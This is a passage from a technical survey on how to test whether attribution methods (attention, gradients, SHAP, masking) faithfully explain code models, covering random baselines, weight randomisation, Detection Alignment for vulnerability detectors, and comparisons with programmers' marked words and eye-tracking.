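In the e-SNLI columns above, attention scored 0.583 on sufficiency, which is worse than random numbers scored. This can't be seen from the raw score alone, so a random baseline is needed. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) centres its evaluation on this comparison, but tests only natural-language tasks, such as judging film reviews and sorting news articles, not code.

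ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation) keeps the top 20% of tokens, removes or replaces the rest, and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{F(x^r) - F(\emptyset)}{F(x) - F(\emptyset)}$$

Here $x^r$ is the altered input and $F(\emptyset)$ is the output for an empty text. In one of the paper's examples, a model rates a review positive with probability 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72 and an empty text gives 0.50, so the two words preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the signal. ICE repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. If the highlighted words preserve more of the signal than 46 of those sets, the win rate is 92%. Random highlights should have a win rate of about 50%.

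Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores for seven language models on four English tasks, which makes 56 settings. When they deleted the unselected tokens, the win rate fell below 50% in 18 settings. Gradient scores accounted for 14 of these, and they often favoured function words at the start of a sentence. Basu and Chakraborty call the 18 settings "anti-faithful", meaning worse than random. That term is too strong for many of them, because about half had win rates between 45% and 50%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. However, an attribution that does no better than chance is also of no use.

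They then repeated the tests with a second operator, their term for a way of altering the input. This operator replaces unselected tokens with tokens from other texts, so the input stays the same length. The table shows some of the win rates.

| Model and task | Scores from | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4% | **42.6%** |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
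| Llama 3.2, IMDB (long reviews) | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention looks slightly better than gradients under deletion and far worse under replacement. Changing the operator moved 5 of the 28 settings with attention scores across the 55% line that Basu and Chakraborty treat as the start of positive evidence. Masking caused even larger problems, and for GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention won 60% of comparisons under deletion but only 13% when the unselected tokens were masked with a marker for unknown words. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to degenerate outputs from a model that never learned to handle masks. Their formula also counts ties as losses, so a model that hardly responds to the remaining tokens would get a low win rate too.

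They also checked whether faithful explanations resembled human ones. On e-SNLI, the overlap between the highlighted words and the words people had marked was almost uncorrelated with the win rate (absolute correlation below 0.04 for all three models tested). With about 400 examples per model, the test could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.14, but a strong correlation on this dataset is unlikely.

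A separate experiment on written reasoning, which used whole steps as units, compared win rates against random steps with raw ERASER-style scores. The two measures gave different verdicts in 53 of 120 settings. In 49 of those, the attribution passed on the raw score but not on the win rate, because removing almost any step lowered the output.

That last problem is likely to be severe for code, since nearly any deletion from the C function breaks it. A random baseline would expose inflated scores, but a ranking with all the brackets at the top could still achieve a high win rate on comprehensiveness just because removing brackets damages the syntax more than removing random tokens does. It would be fairer to draw the random tokens from the same syntactic categories as the highlighted ones, for example by comparing three highlighted identifiers with three random identifiers. ICE's replacement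 operator would also need changing, because tokens borrowed from other programs seldom fit the grammar around them.

### Scrambling the model's weights

A randomisation check tests an attribution method without masking any of the input. The analyst computes attribution scores for the trained model, replaces its weights with random numbers, and computes the scores again for the same input and label. Replacing the weights removes everything the model learned, so the scores should change. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the scores mostly reflect the program's text or the network's architecture.

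Some of the heat maps described earlier could fail a test that compares a trained model with a scrambled one. In a left-to-right model, early tokens receive more total attention even when attention is spread evenly, so both models could produce much the same map. It is better to compare token scores before adding them up by line, because the long signature can rank first even when the token scores are noise. The embeddings need scrambling too, or input times gradient might rank the same tokens highest in both models just because their embedding vectors are long.

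Passing the check is only weak evidence that an attribution is faithful. Gradient noise also passes, because it changes completely when the weights change, even though it was meaningless to begin with. The check can catch only one kind of failure, as can the nonsense sentences that Vitale and colleagues inserted to test FeatureSHAP.

The same idea works for probes, as the random-layer baseline for *AST-Probe* showed. Some results fail this comparison. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites studies in which probes read information accurately from randomised embeddings, and others in which random sparse autoencoders matched trained ones on standard tests.

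*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes a related check that controls what the model could have learned instead of changing its weights. Its models had no reason to associate any word or position with a label, so if an attribution method consistently favours certain words or positions, the bias probably comes from the method. The paper also applies comprehensiveness and sufficiency to these models, but predicts that the results will be hard to interpret because there is little for these metrics to detect when a model doesn't rely on any particular part of the input.

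### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, with two conditions. The first is agreement. For every intervention in a stated family, the attribution must predict the change in the model's output to within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta F - \widehat{\Delta F}| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta F$ is the observed change and $\widehat{\Delta F}$ is the change implied by the attribution scores. In the paper's strictest version, the prediction has to come from the scores alone, without running the model on the altered input. Otherwise leave-one-out would agree perfectly with the deletions it was calculated from.

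The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training included the altered states or explicitly prepared the model for them. Otherwise, the model's response to a masked program is off-distribution extrapolation, and predicting it correctly is weak evidence of how the model treats normal programs.

By this standard, gradients and probes are most likely to fail on agreement, and occlusion and SHAP on validity.

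The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company whose own model meets the validity condition for masks by design. The definition suits the company's product, but that doesn't make it a bad one. One advantage is that it requires people to specify which interventions they mean, since an attribution can be faithful for renaming variables but unfaithful for changing operators.

An attribution that meets both conditions still applies only to one trained model. According to the paper, two models with the same accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input. A team that retrains its detector would have to run the tests again.

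### Which edits to code could qualify

For programs, the validity condition rules out most single-token deletions but leaves several useful edits. Whether an edit qualifies depends on the model's training.

| Edit | Where training could support it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `<=` with `<` | Detectors trained on functions before and after a fix | The two versions may split into different numbers of tokens |
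| Rename `buf` throughout | Most code models, if the new name is common | The new name has associations of its own |
| Cut off the end of the file | Left-to-right generators, which learn from every prefix | A detector trained on whole functions has rarely seen this |
| Cover one token with a mask | CodeBERT's original training | Training it further as a detector normally involves no masks |
| Remove a passage and mark the gap | Generators trained to fill gaps | The model learned to write the missing code, not to judge the rest |
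| Drop a sentence from an English request | Generators trained on many kinds of request | The shorter request may be ambiguous |

The operator and the name are the strongest candidates for the C function. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned some of their detectors on vulnerable functions together with the patched versions, so the training data for those detectors included small repairs of this kind. Random names such as `x7q` are harder to justify, unless the developers used them to make the detector more robust.

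Developers can also make an edit valid by training the model on it. F-Fidelity, which Basu and Chakraborty discuss, fine-tunes a model on altered inputs before evaluating explanations, and Khati and colleagues similarly trained their Python model on programs with half the tokens missing. Basu and Chakraborty object that this measures how faithful an explanation would be if the model understood altered inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know how faithful it is to the model in use. The objection no longer applies if the developers deploy the fine-tuned model.

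*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* recommends keeping edits to hidden states within the range of values the model normally produces. Patching in a state from another valid program comes closer to this than adding a large steering vector, although the resulting combination of states can still be one the model doesn't normally produce.

Valid edits can test an attribution only if it predicts their effect. A mask-based score for `<=` describes the effect of hiding the operator, so it doesn't predict the effect of changing it to `<`. In the earlier example, the score was 0.11, while that change lowered the output by 0.77. The gradient estimate for replacing one token with another does predict the effect of the change, because it is calculated for that pair of operators. In the example, it predicted a drop of 0.02, which is too far from 0.77 to pass under any sensible tolerance.

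An analyst could run this test on a few hundred renamings and operator changes, recording each predicted change before running the detector on the edited program. The analyst should also compare the prediction errors with those of a baseline, such as an attribution that gives every token a score of zero. If most of the edits move the detector's output by less than 0.1, that baseline would pass with a tolerance of 0.1.

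## Comparing attributions with vulnerable lines and with programmers

Researchers can compare an attribution with a human reference, such as the lines a dataset marks as vulnerable or the places where programmers look. The model only receives the original program, so this avoids unnatural inputs and the work of running the model on every edited program. But if the attribution and the reference disagree, the cause could be the model, the attribution method or the reference.

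A heat map of the C function might rank the signature first while a dataset labels only line 2 as vulnerable. The table gives one way each of the three could produce this mismatch.

| Cause | What might have happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The detector relied on the name `buf` | Renaming `buf` lowers the output, but changing `<=` to `<` doesn't |
| Attribution method | The detector relied on `<=`, but adding up token scores favoured the longest line | Changing `<=` to `<` lowers the output sharply |
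| Reference labels | The detector relied on how the signature declares `buf` and `n`, which is relevant to the flaw but has no label | Reviewers who can see the rest of the program mark the signature too |

Several of these can apply at once. A match can also be misleading. If the dataset had labelled the longest line as vulnerable, a method that favours long lines would have matched the label whatever the detector relied on.

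### Detection Alignment

Pintore and colleagues compare attributions with labelled lines using a measure they call Detection Alignment. They compute token scores from attention in the first encoder layer, from attention in the last one, with AttnLRP, and with integrated gradients. They then sum the token scores in each line and rescale the sums to between 0 and 1.

The measure adapts Jaccard similarity, the ratio of overlap to union that Khati and colleagues used for CodeQ. Ordinary sets would require a cutoff for which lines count as highlighted. Pintore and colleagues use fuzzy sets instead, in which a line can be a partial member:

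$$\text{DA} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

Here $r_l$ is the rescaled score of line $l$, and $g_l$ is 1 if the dataset labels the line as vulnerable and 0 otherwise. A perfect attribution gives every line labelled vulnerable a score of 1 and every other line a score of 0.

For example, the invented line sums used earlier for the C function were 0.42, 0.34, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.08. Dividing by the largest gives 1.00, 0.81, 0.29, 0.10 and 0.19. If the dataset labels line 2, the numerator is 0.81. In the denominator, line 2 counts as 1 and the other lines keep their scores, for a total of 2.57. The next table shows the results for different labels.

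| Labelled as vulnerable | Numerator | Denominator | Detection Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 2, where the repair belongs | 0.81 | 2.57 | 0.31 |
| Line 3, where the illegal read happens | 0.29 | 3.10 | 0.09 |
| Both lines | 1.10 | 3.29 | 0.33 |

Every row uses the same detector and attribution, but the result more than triples depending on the labels. A competent reviewer could defend any of these labels.

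Pintore and colleagues trained three detectors (CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small) on each of three datasets of C and C++ functions (BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul). They tested all the models on BigVul, for which they had line labels, and averaged Detection Alignment over 1,055 vulnerable functions. A vulnerable function that a detector missed counted as 0.

| Trained on | Detector | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
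|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | **0.93** | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | **0.138** |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
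| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

The table leaves out LineVul trained on PrimeVul, which had an F1 score below 0.01. Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without a vulnerability drive most of the correct predictions, probably because the detectors learned spurious correlations.

### What the low scores can show

A Detection Alignment score near 0.1, though low, can be compatible with a good attribution. In one BigVul function, the labelled line copies a string with `strcpy`, which writes past the end of the allocated memory if the string is too long. First-layer attention gives this line a score of 0.35, and Detection Alignment is 0.3538/8.3921, or 0.04. If the line had received the highest possible score, 1, and the other lines' scores had stayed the same, Detection Alignment would have been 1/8.3921, or 0.12. The denominator wouldn't change because it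 already counts a labelled line as 1. An attribution that ranks the vulnerable line first could therefore get about the same Detection Alignment as most of those in the table.

This happens because moderate scores on many other lines add up. In a 20-line function with one labelled line, scoring that line 1 and the others 0.2 gives 0.21, while scoring every line 1 gives 0.05. Pintore and colleagues don't report what random line scores would achieve on BigVul, so it is hard to say whether 0.12 is better than chance. The rank of the labelled line would be easier to interpret.

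The models trained on Devign have about the same Detection Alignment as LineVul and CodeT5 trained on BigVul, even though they are much worse at detecting vulnerabilities. LineVul and CodeT5 have F1 scores above 0.9. The models trained on Devign hardly do better than a detector that flags every function, which would score about 0.1 because only about 1 in 18 functions in the BigVul test set is vulnerable. The successful detectors may owe their success to unrelated lines, but Detection Alignment may also depend mostly on things all these models share, such as the length of the functions and the way the method adds up token scores.

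Some of the low scores have more mundane causes. The detectors read at most 510 tokens of code, which cut off the end of 426 of the 1,055 functions. No attribution method could have found a labelled line in the missing part. Vulnerable functions that the detectors missed also lower the averages for PrimeVul, but they can't fully explain them. With an F1 score of 0.17, CodeBERT must have found at least 9% of the vulnerable functions. At a typical alignment of 0.1, these alone would produce an average of about 0.009, roughly 200 times the 0.00004 reported for first-layer attention.

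The attention formula as printed adds up the weights that a token gives to all the others, which always sum to 1 in each head. With 12 heads, every token would score 12 and the longest line would always rank first. This is presumably a notation error, since the paper describes the result as the importance of the token itself.

Using four attribution methods makes it less likely that one bad method caused the results. But similar averages don't mean that the methods highlight the same lines, and all four results depend on summing attributions over lines and on the same labels. Pintore and colleagues suggest using tests of attribution quality to separate errors in the explanations from errors in the detectors.

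The best clue about the model comes from the `strcpy` function. CodeBERT, trained on Devign, correctly flagged it, but attention was high on several other lines, including one that calls `memcpy`. In Devign, `memcpy` appears in 766 of 10,018 vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36, so the detector may have learned to treat `memcpy` as a warning sign. Establishing this would also require knowing how common `memcpy` is in Devign's safe functions. A more direct test would be to replace the call with an equivalent loop and check whether the detector's output falls.

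The claim about spurious correlations is still quite likely to be true, because other evidence supports it more strongly. Some detectors fine-tuned by Huang and colleagues flagged about 95% of functions whose vulnerability had been repaired, and P2IM often showed that detectors didn't need the bug to produce their label. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a simple classifier that received only each function's word counts. It scored about as well as leading detectors on popular datasets. This shows that the detectors could do well without analysing the vulnerability, though it doesn't prove that they use word counts.

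### Vulnerabilities that depend on other code

The reference labels also depend on how the function is called, which is a more serious problem than disagreement over lines 2 and 3. The C function doesn't specify the length of `buf`, so it is safe if every caller allocates n + 1 elements or never passes i = n. Anyone who labels line 2 as vulnerable is assuming that neither condition holds.

Risse and colleagues examined real functions, both vulnerable and safe, from the most widely used datasets and found that over 90% could not be judged without more context. One of their examples divides by a parameter, `num_splits`. The program crashes if `num_splits` is zero, but the function doesn't show whether its callers rule that out. They also cite earlier work which found that the patched code and the code where the vulnerability takes effect were in different functions in about a quarter of cases.

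Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, estimated that 99 of 138 vulnerable functions (72%) required evidence from elsewhere in the program. This evidence was most often in a function that the vulnerable one called (60% of these cases), followed by checks in the code that called it (19%). In one case, a function reads a character from a text buffer without checking for the end. The danger becomes clear only from the definition of the buffer and from a caller that can move the reading position too far. A language model made these judgements after being given a summary of the confirmed defect, so the 72% figure is only a rough guide.

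A detector that receives one function can't base its label on evidence from another, so if it performs well, it must be using cues that merely tend to accompany vulnerabilities. That supports Pintore and colleagues' conclusion about the models. But when evidence is missing from the function, the labelled line often isn't enough for anyone to recognise the vulnerability. Even a detector that reasoned sensibly would have to look at other lines for hints about the size of an array or how the function is usually called, which would lower its Detection Alignment score.

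One possible solution is to include the context in the reference. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model reports potential vulnerabilities with their cause and the conditions that would make them real. For the C function, a correct report might state that the comparison allows an illegal read if `buf` has only n elements and a caller can pass i = n. Unlike with a highlighted line, a reader can check such a report against the rest of the program.

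### Words that programmers consider important

For code generation, the reference can be the words in the task description that a programmer would pay attention to. In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected these words for 1,138 short Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP. Two programmers marked the important words, on average about 7 of the 30 in each description. Nearly half were properties such as "first" or "all", and most of the rest were operations and conditions.

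Kou and colleagues compared these words with attributions for GPT-4 and five smaller open models. Of the twelve attribution methods they tried, six used attention, four used gradients and two changed the input. Of the last two, SHAP deleted words, while BERT masking replaced each word with the one BERT predicted was most likely in that position and measured how much the generated program changed.

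The table gives F1 scores for the match between the five highest-scoring tokens and the marked words. For attention and gradients, it uses the version that Kou and colleagues computed while the model read the task. CodeGen and CodeParrot are two of the open models.

| Method | CodeGen | CodeParrot | Average of the five open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention | 9.0% | 30.3% | 24.6% |
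| Last-layer attention | 28.6% | **51.7%** | 28.8% |
| Saliency | 39.8% | 47.2% | 37.5% |
| Input times gradient | 38.8% | 48.4% | 37.9% |
| SHAP | 30.0% | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| BERT masking | **47.1%** | 46.9% | **45.7%** |

CodeGen's score is 9.0% with first-layer attention and 47.1% with BERT masking, although the model, tasks and marked words are the same. Someone who used only first-layer attention would conclude that CodeGen gives very little weight to the important words. BERT masking would suggest that the model and programmers rely on a fair number of the same words.

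Kou and colleagues recommend BERT masking because it agreed best with the programmers overall, though last-layer attention did better for CodeParrot. SHAP also works by changing the input, but on average it did worse than every gradient method. The paper reports that BERT masking leads on both of its measures of agreement for the top ten tokens, but its results contradict this for Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. BERT masking averaged 0.26, and input times gradient reached 0.31.

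Some of BERT masking's lead might also come from BERT itself, because a word that BERT restores is given no importance. In "return the first element of the list", BERT can easily restore "the" but is less likely to restore "first". The method therefore gives more weight to words that are hard to guess, which are often the ones people consider important. This would explain why its scores for the five open models were so close together (44–47%), even though the models solved between 4% and 24% of tasks. Comparing the words programmers chose with BERT's predictions, without running a code model, would show how much of the agreement comes from this effect.

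Higher agreement with programmers was not associated with better code either. CodeParrot, which had the highest agreement of all under last-layer attention, solved only 3.6% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 67% but had the lowest agreement under BERT masking, 30.0%. Kou and colleagues infer that the models don't reason about programming tasks as people do. This may well be true for GPT-4, but the attribution methods give such different results that it is hard to conclude this from any one of them.

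### Explaining wrong programs

Kou and colleagues then checked whether the attribution scores from BERT masking could explain the errors in 211 incorrect programs by CodeGen and GPT-4. They judged that the scores explained 57 of the errors (27%), 54 of CodeGen's 172 but only 3 of GPT-4's 39.

In 32 of the 57 cases, the model seemed to have neglected an important word or phrase. For instance, one task asked for a function that matches an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen's program required at least one "b", and none of the highest-scoring words came from "followed by zero or more". In the other 25 cases, the right words scored high but the model wrote the wrong code. When asked for Bell numbers, a sequence from combinatorics, it wrote a function for factorials, even though "bell" had a high score. Here the attribution rules out that the model neglected the word, but doesn't show why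 the program is wrong.

That leaves 32 of 211 errors, or 15%, that neglected words might explain. Interpreting this figure requires a comparison with correct programs, which Kou and colleagues don't report. CodeGen's five highest-scoring tokens covered only 43% of the marked words on average. If marked words are missing from the top five just as often when the program is correct, their absence doesn't explain the mistakes. One could test the "a" and "b" example by changing "zero or more" to "one or more" in the task. If CodeGen wrote the same program for both versions, it would be fair to conclude that it had ignored the phrase.

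### What users preferred

In a separate study, 22 students rated attributions for eight of CodeGen's programs on a scale from 1 to 7. They saw the ten highest-scoring tokens from each of SHAP, input times gradient and attention (the paper is inconsistent about whether this meant the last layer or all layers). They liked SHAP best, and when asked whether the highlights matched their own attention, they gave it an average of 5.13, compared with 4.59 for gradients and 3.62 for attention.

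The marked words suggest the opposite. For the same model and number of tokens, SHAP's F1 score was 41.1%, while input times gradient scored 49.2%. The two references came from different people and covered different numbers of tasks, so both could be right. But agreement with programmers can change depending on who the programmers are and how researchers question them. The students didn't rate BERT masking, which had matched the marked words best.

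They also rated SHAP highest for explaining why the model had succeeded or failed, but the rating measures plausibility, as in the FeatureSHAP survey. After seeing the highlights, 14 of the 22 still did not trust the model.

### Eye-tracking studies

Eye-tracking records where programmers look, without asking them what they consider important. In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 25 developers in 92 sessions while they answered questions about Python, C++ and C# programs, such as what would happen without a certain function call. Three models answered the same questions. For each character, the researchers compared how long it was in a developer's field of view with how much attention the model gave it.

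The rank correlation was 0.22 for CodeGen, 0.20 for InCoder and only 0.04 for GPT-J, which was trained mainly on ordinary text. These correlations are weak, but the difference between the models suggests that training on code matters. Agreement was higher when both the model and the developer answered correctly than when both were wrong, but only for InCoder.

Paltenghi and colleagues also tried to predict which line a developer would look at next. Their method, follow-up attention, compares the positions that attend to one token in one layer with the positions that attend to another token in the next layer. If the two sets are largely the same, the second token is treated as a likely place to look next. The method's three most likely lines overlapped with those from a developer's session by 47%, compared with 42.3% for predictions based on another developer's session. But when the comparison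 covered the ranking of all lines, two developers' rankings agreed more closely with each other (0.56) than the method's ranking did with a developer's (0.49).

Much of this success may come from simple properties of the text. Developers tend to stay near the line they are reading, and a baseline that used only position beat one that pointed to other occurrences of the same token. Follow-up attention also worked well with just the earliest layers, and Paltenghi and colleagues suggest that the token embeddings might almost be enough. The model has done very little computation by that stage, so these predictions are weak evidence that it reaches its answers the way developers do. An editor could still use them to suggest where to look.

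*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) found no overall agreement between models' SHAP scores and programmers' gaze. The study used gaze recordings of 27 programmers who had summarised Java methods in English, and computed SHAP scores for six models on 68 of these methods. No model's scores had a statistically significant correlation with gaze on more than 22% of the methods. The significant correlations were often around 0.5 or −0.5, so they largely cancelled out. Two different models, by contrast, agreed significantly with each other on 85% of the methods.

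Better agreement was not associated with better summaries either. This result is less informative because Li and colleagues included only cases with a significant correlation. Judging from their reported correlations and p-values, there were about 48 such cases out of a possible 408, too few to detect a weak relationship.

These studies differ in so many ways that their results don't really contradict each other:

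| Study | Task | Human reference | Source of the model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues | Write Python from an English description | Words that two programmers marked | Attention, gradients and changes to the input |
| Paltenghi and colleagues | Answer a question about a program | Time each character was in view | Attention |
| Li and colleagues | Summarise a Java method | Time spent on each syntax token, without brackets | SHAP |

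The task changes what people need to read. To summarise the C function, a programmer might look at its name and the `return` statement, whereas someone asked what happens when i = n would study the comparison. The attribution method matters at least as much, as Kou and colleagues' results for CodeGen show. The unit of text to which glances are assigned can also affect the correlation. Paltenghi and colleagues credited each glance to several neighbouring characters and to the lines above and below, which spreads the human scores smoothly over the text, while Li and colleagues assigned each glance to a single token. Finding out which difference is responsible would require applying several attribution methods to the same models and recordings, then repeating the comparison for another task.

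Gaze is also an imperfect record of what a person's answer depends on. A programmer might spend several seconds working out what `buf` and `n` refer to, then notice the wrong operator in an instant. Most of the recorded gaze time would be on the signature, although the answer depended on `<=`.

### What agreement with people can establish

Agreement with programmers is good evidence that an attribution is plausible, at least to programmers like those in the study, and can be a first sign that it would be useful. To establish usefulness, researchers need to measure a result, such as whether reviewers find more bugs with the attribution's highlights than with random ones. The work on follow-up attention comes fairly close to testing usefulness because predicting the next line is a practical task, but the developers in the study never used the predictions.

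Agreement with labelled vulnerable lines or with programmers doesn't show that an attribution is faithful to the model. For example, an attribution that gives `<=` a high score would match the dataset's label even if the detector relied only on the name `buf` and would miss the same bug in a function whose array is called `list`.

Training can also increase this agreement. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) fine-tunes language models on eye-tracking data so that their attention weights resemble programmers' gaze. This makes sense when the goal is to predict where people will look, but Kou and colleagues suggest a similar training penalty for code generators, and Pintore and colleagues want to use Detection Alignment in training detectors. Such training might improve models by teaching them to use more relevant code. It could also change only the attributions,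 because Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights can lead to almost the same prediction. A detector trained this way would need testing on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, where its labels would show whether it had learned to recognise the flaw.
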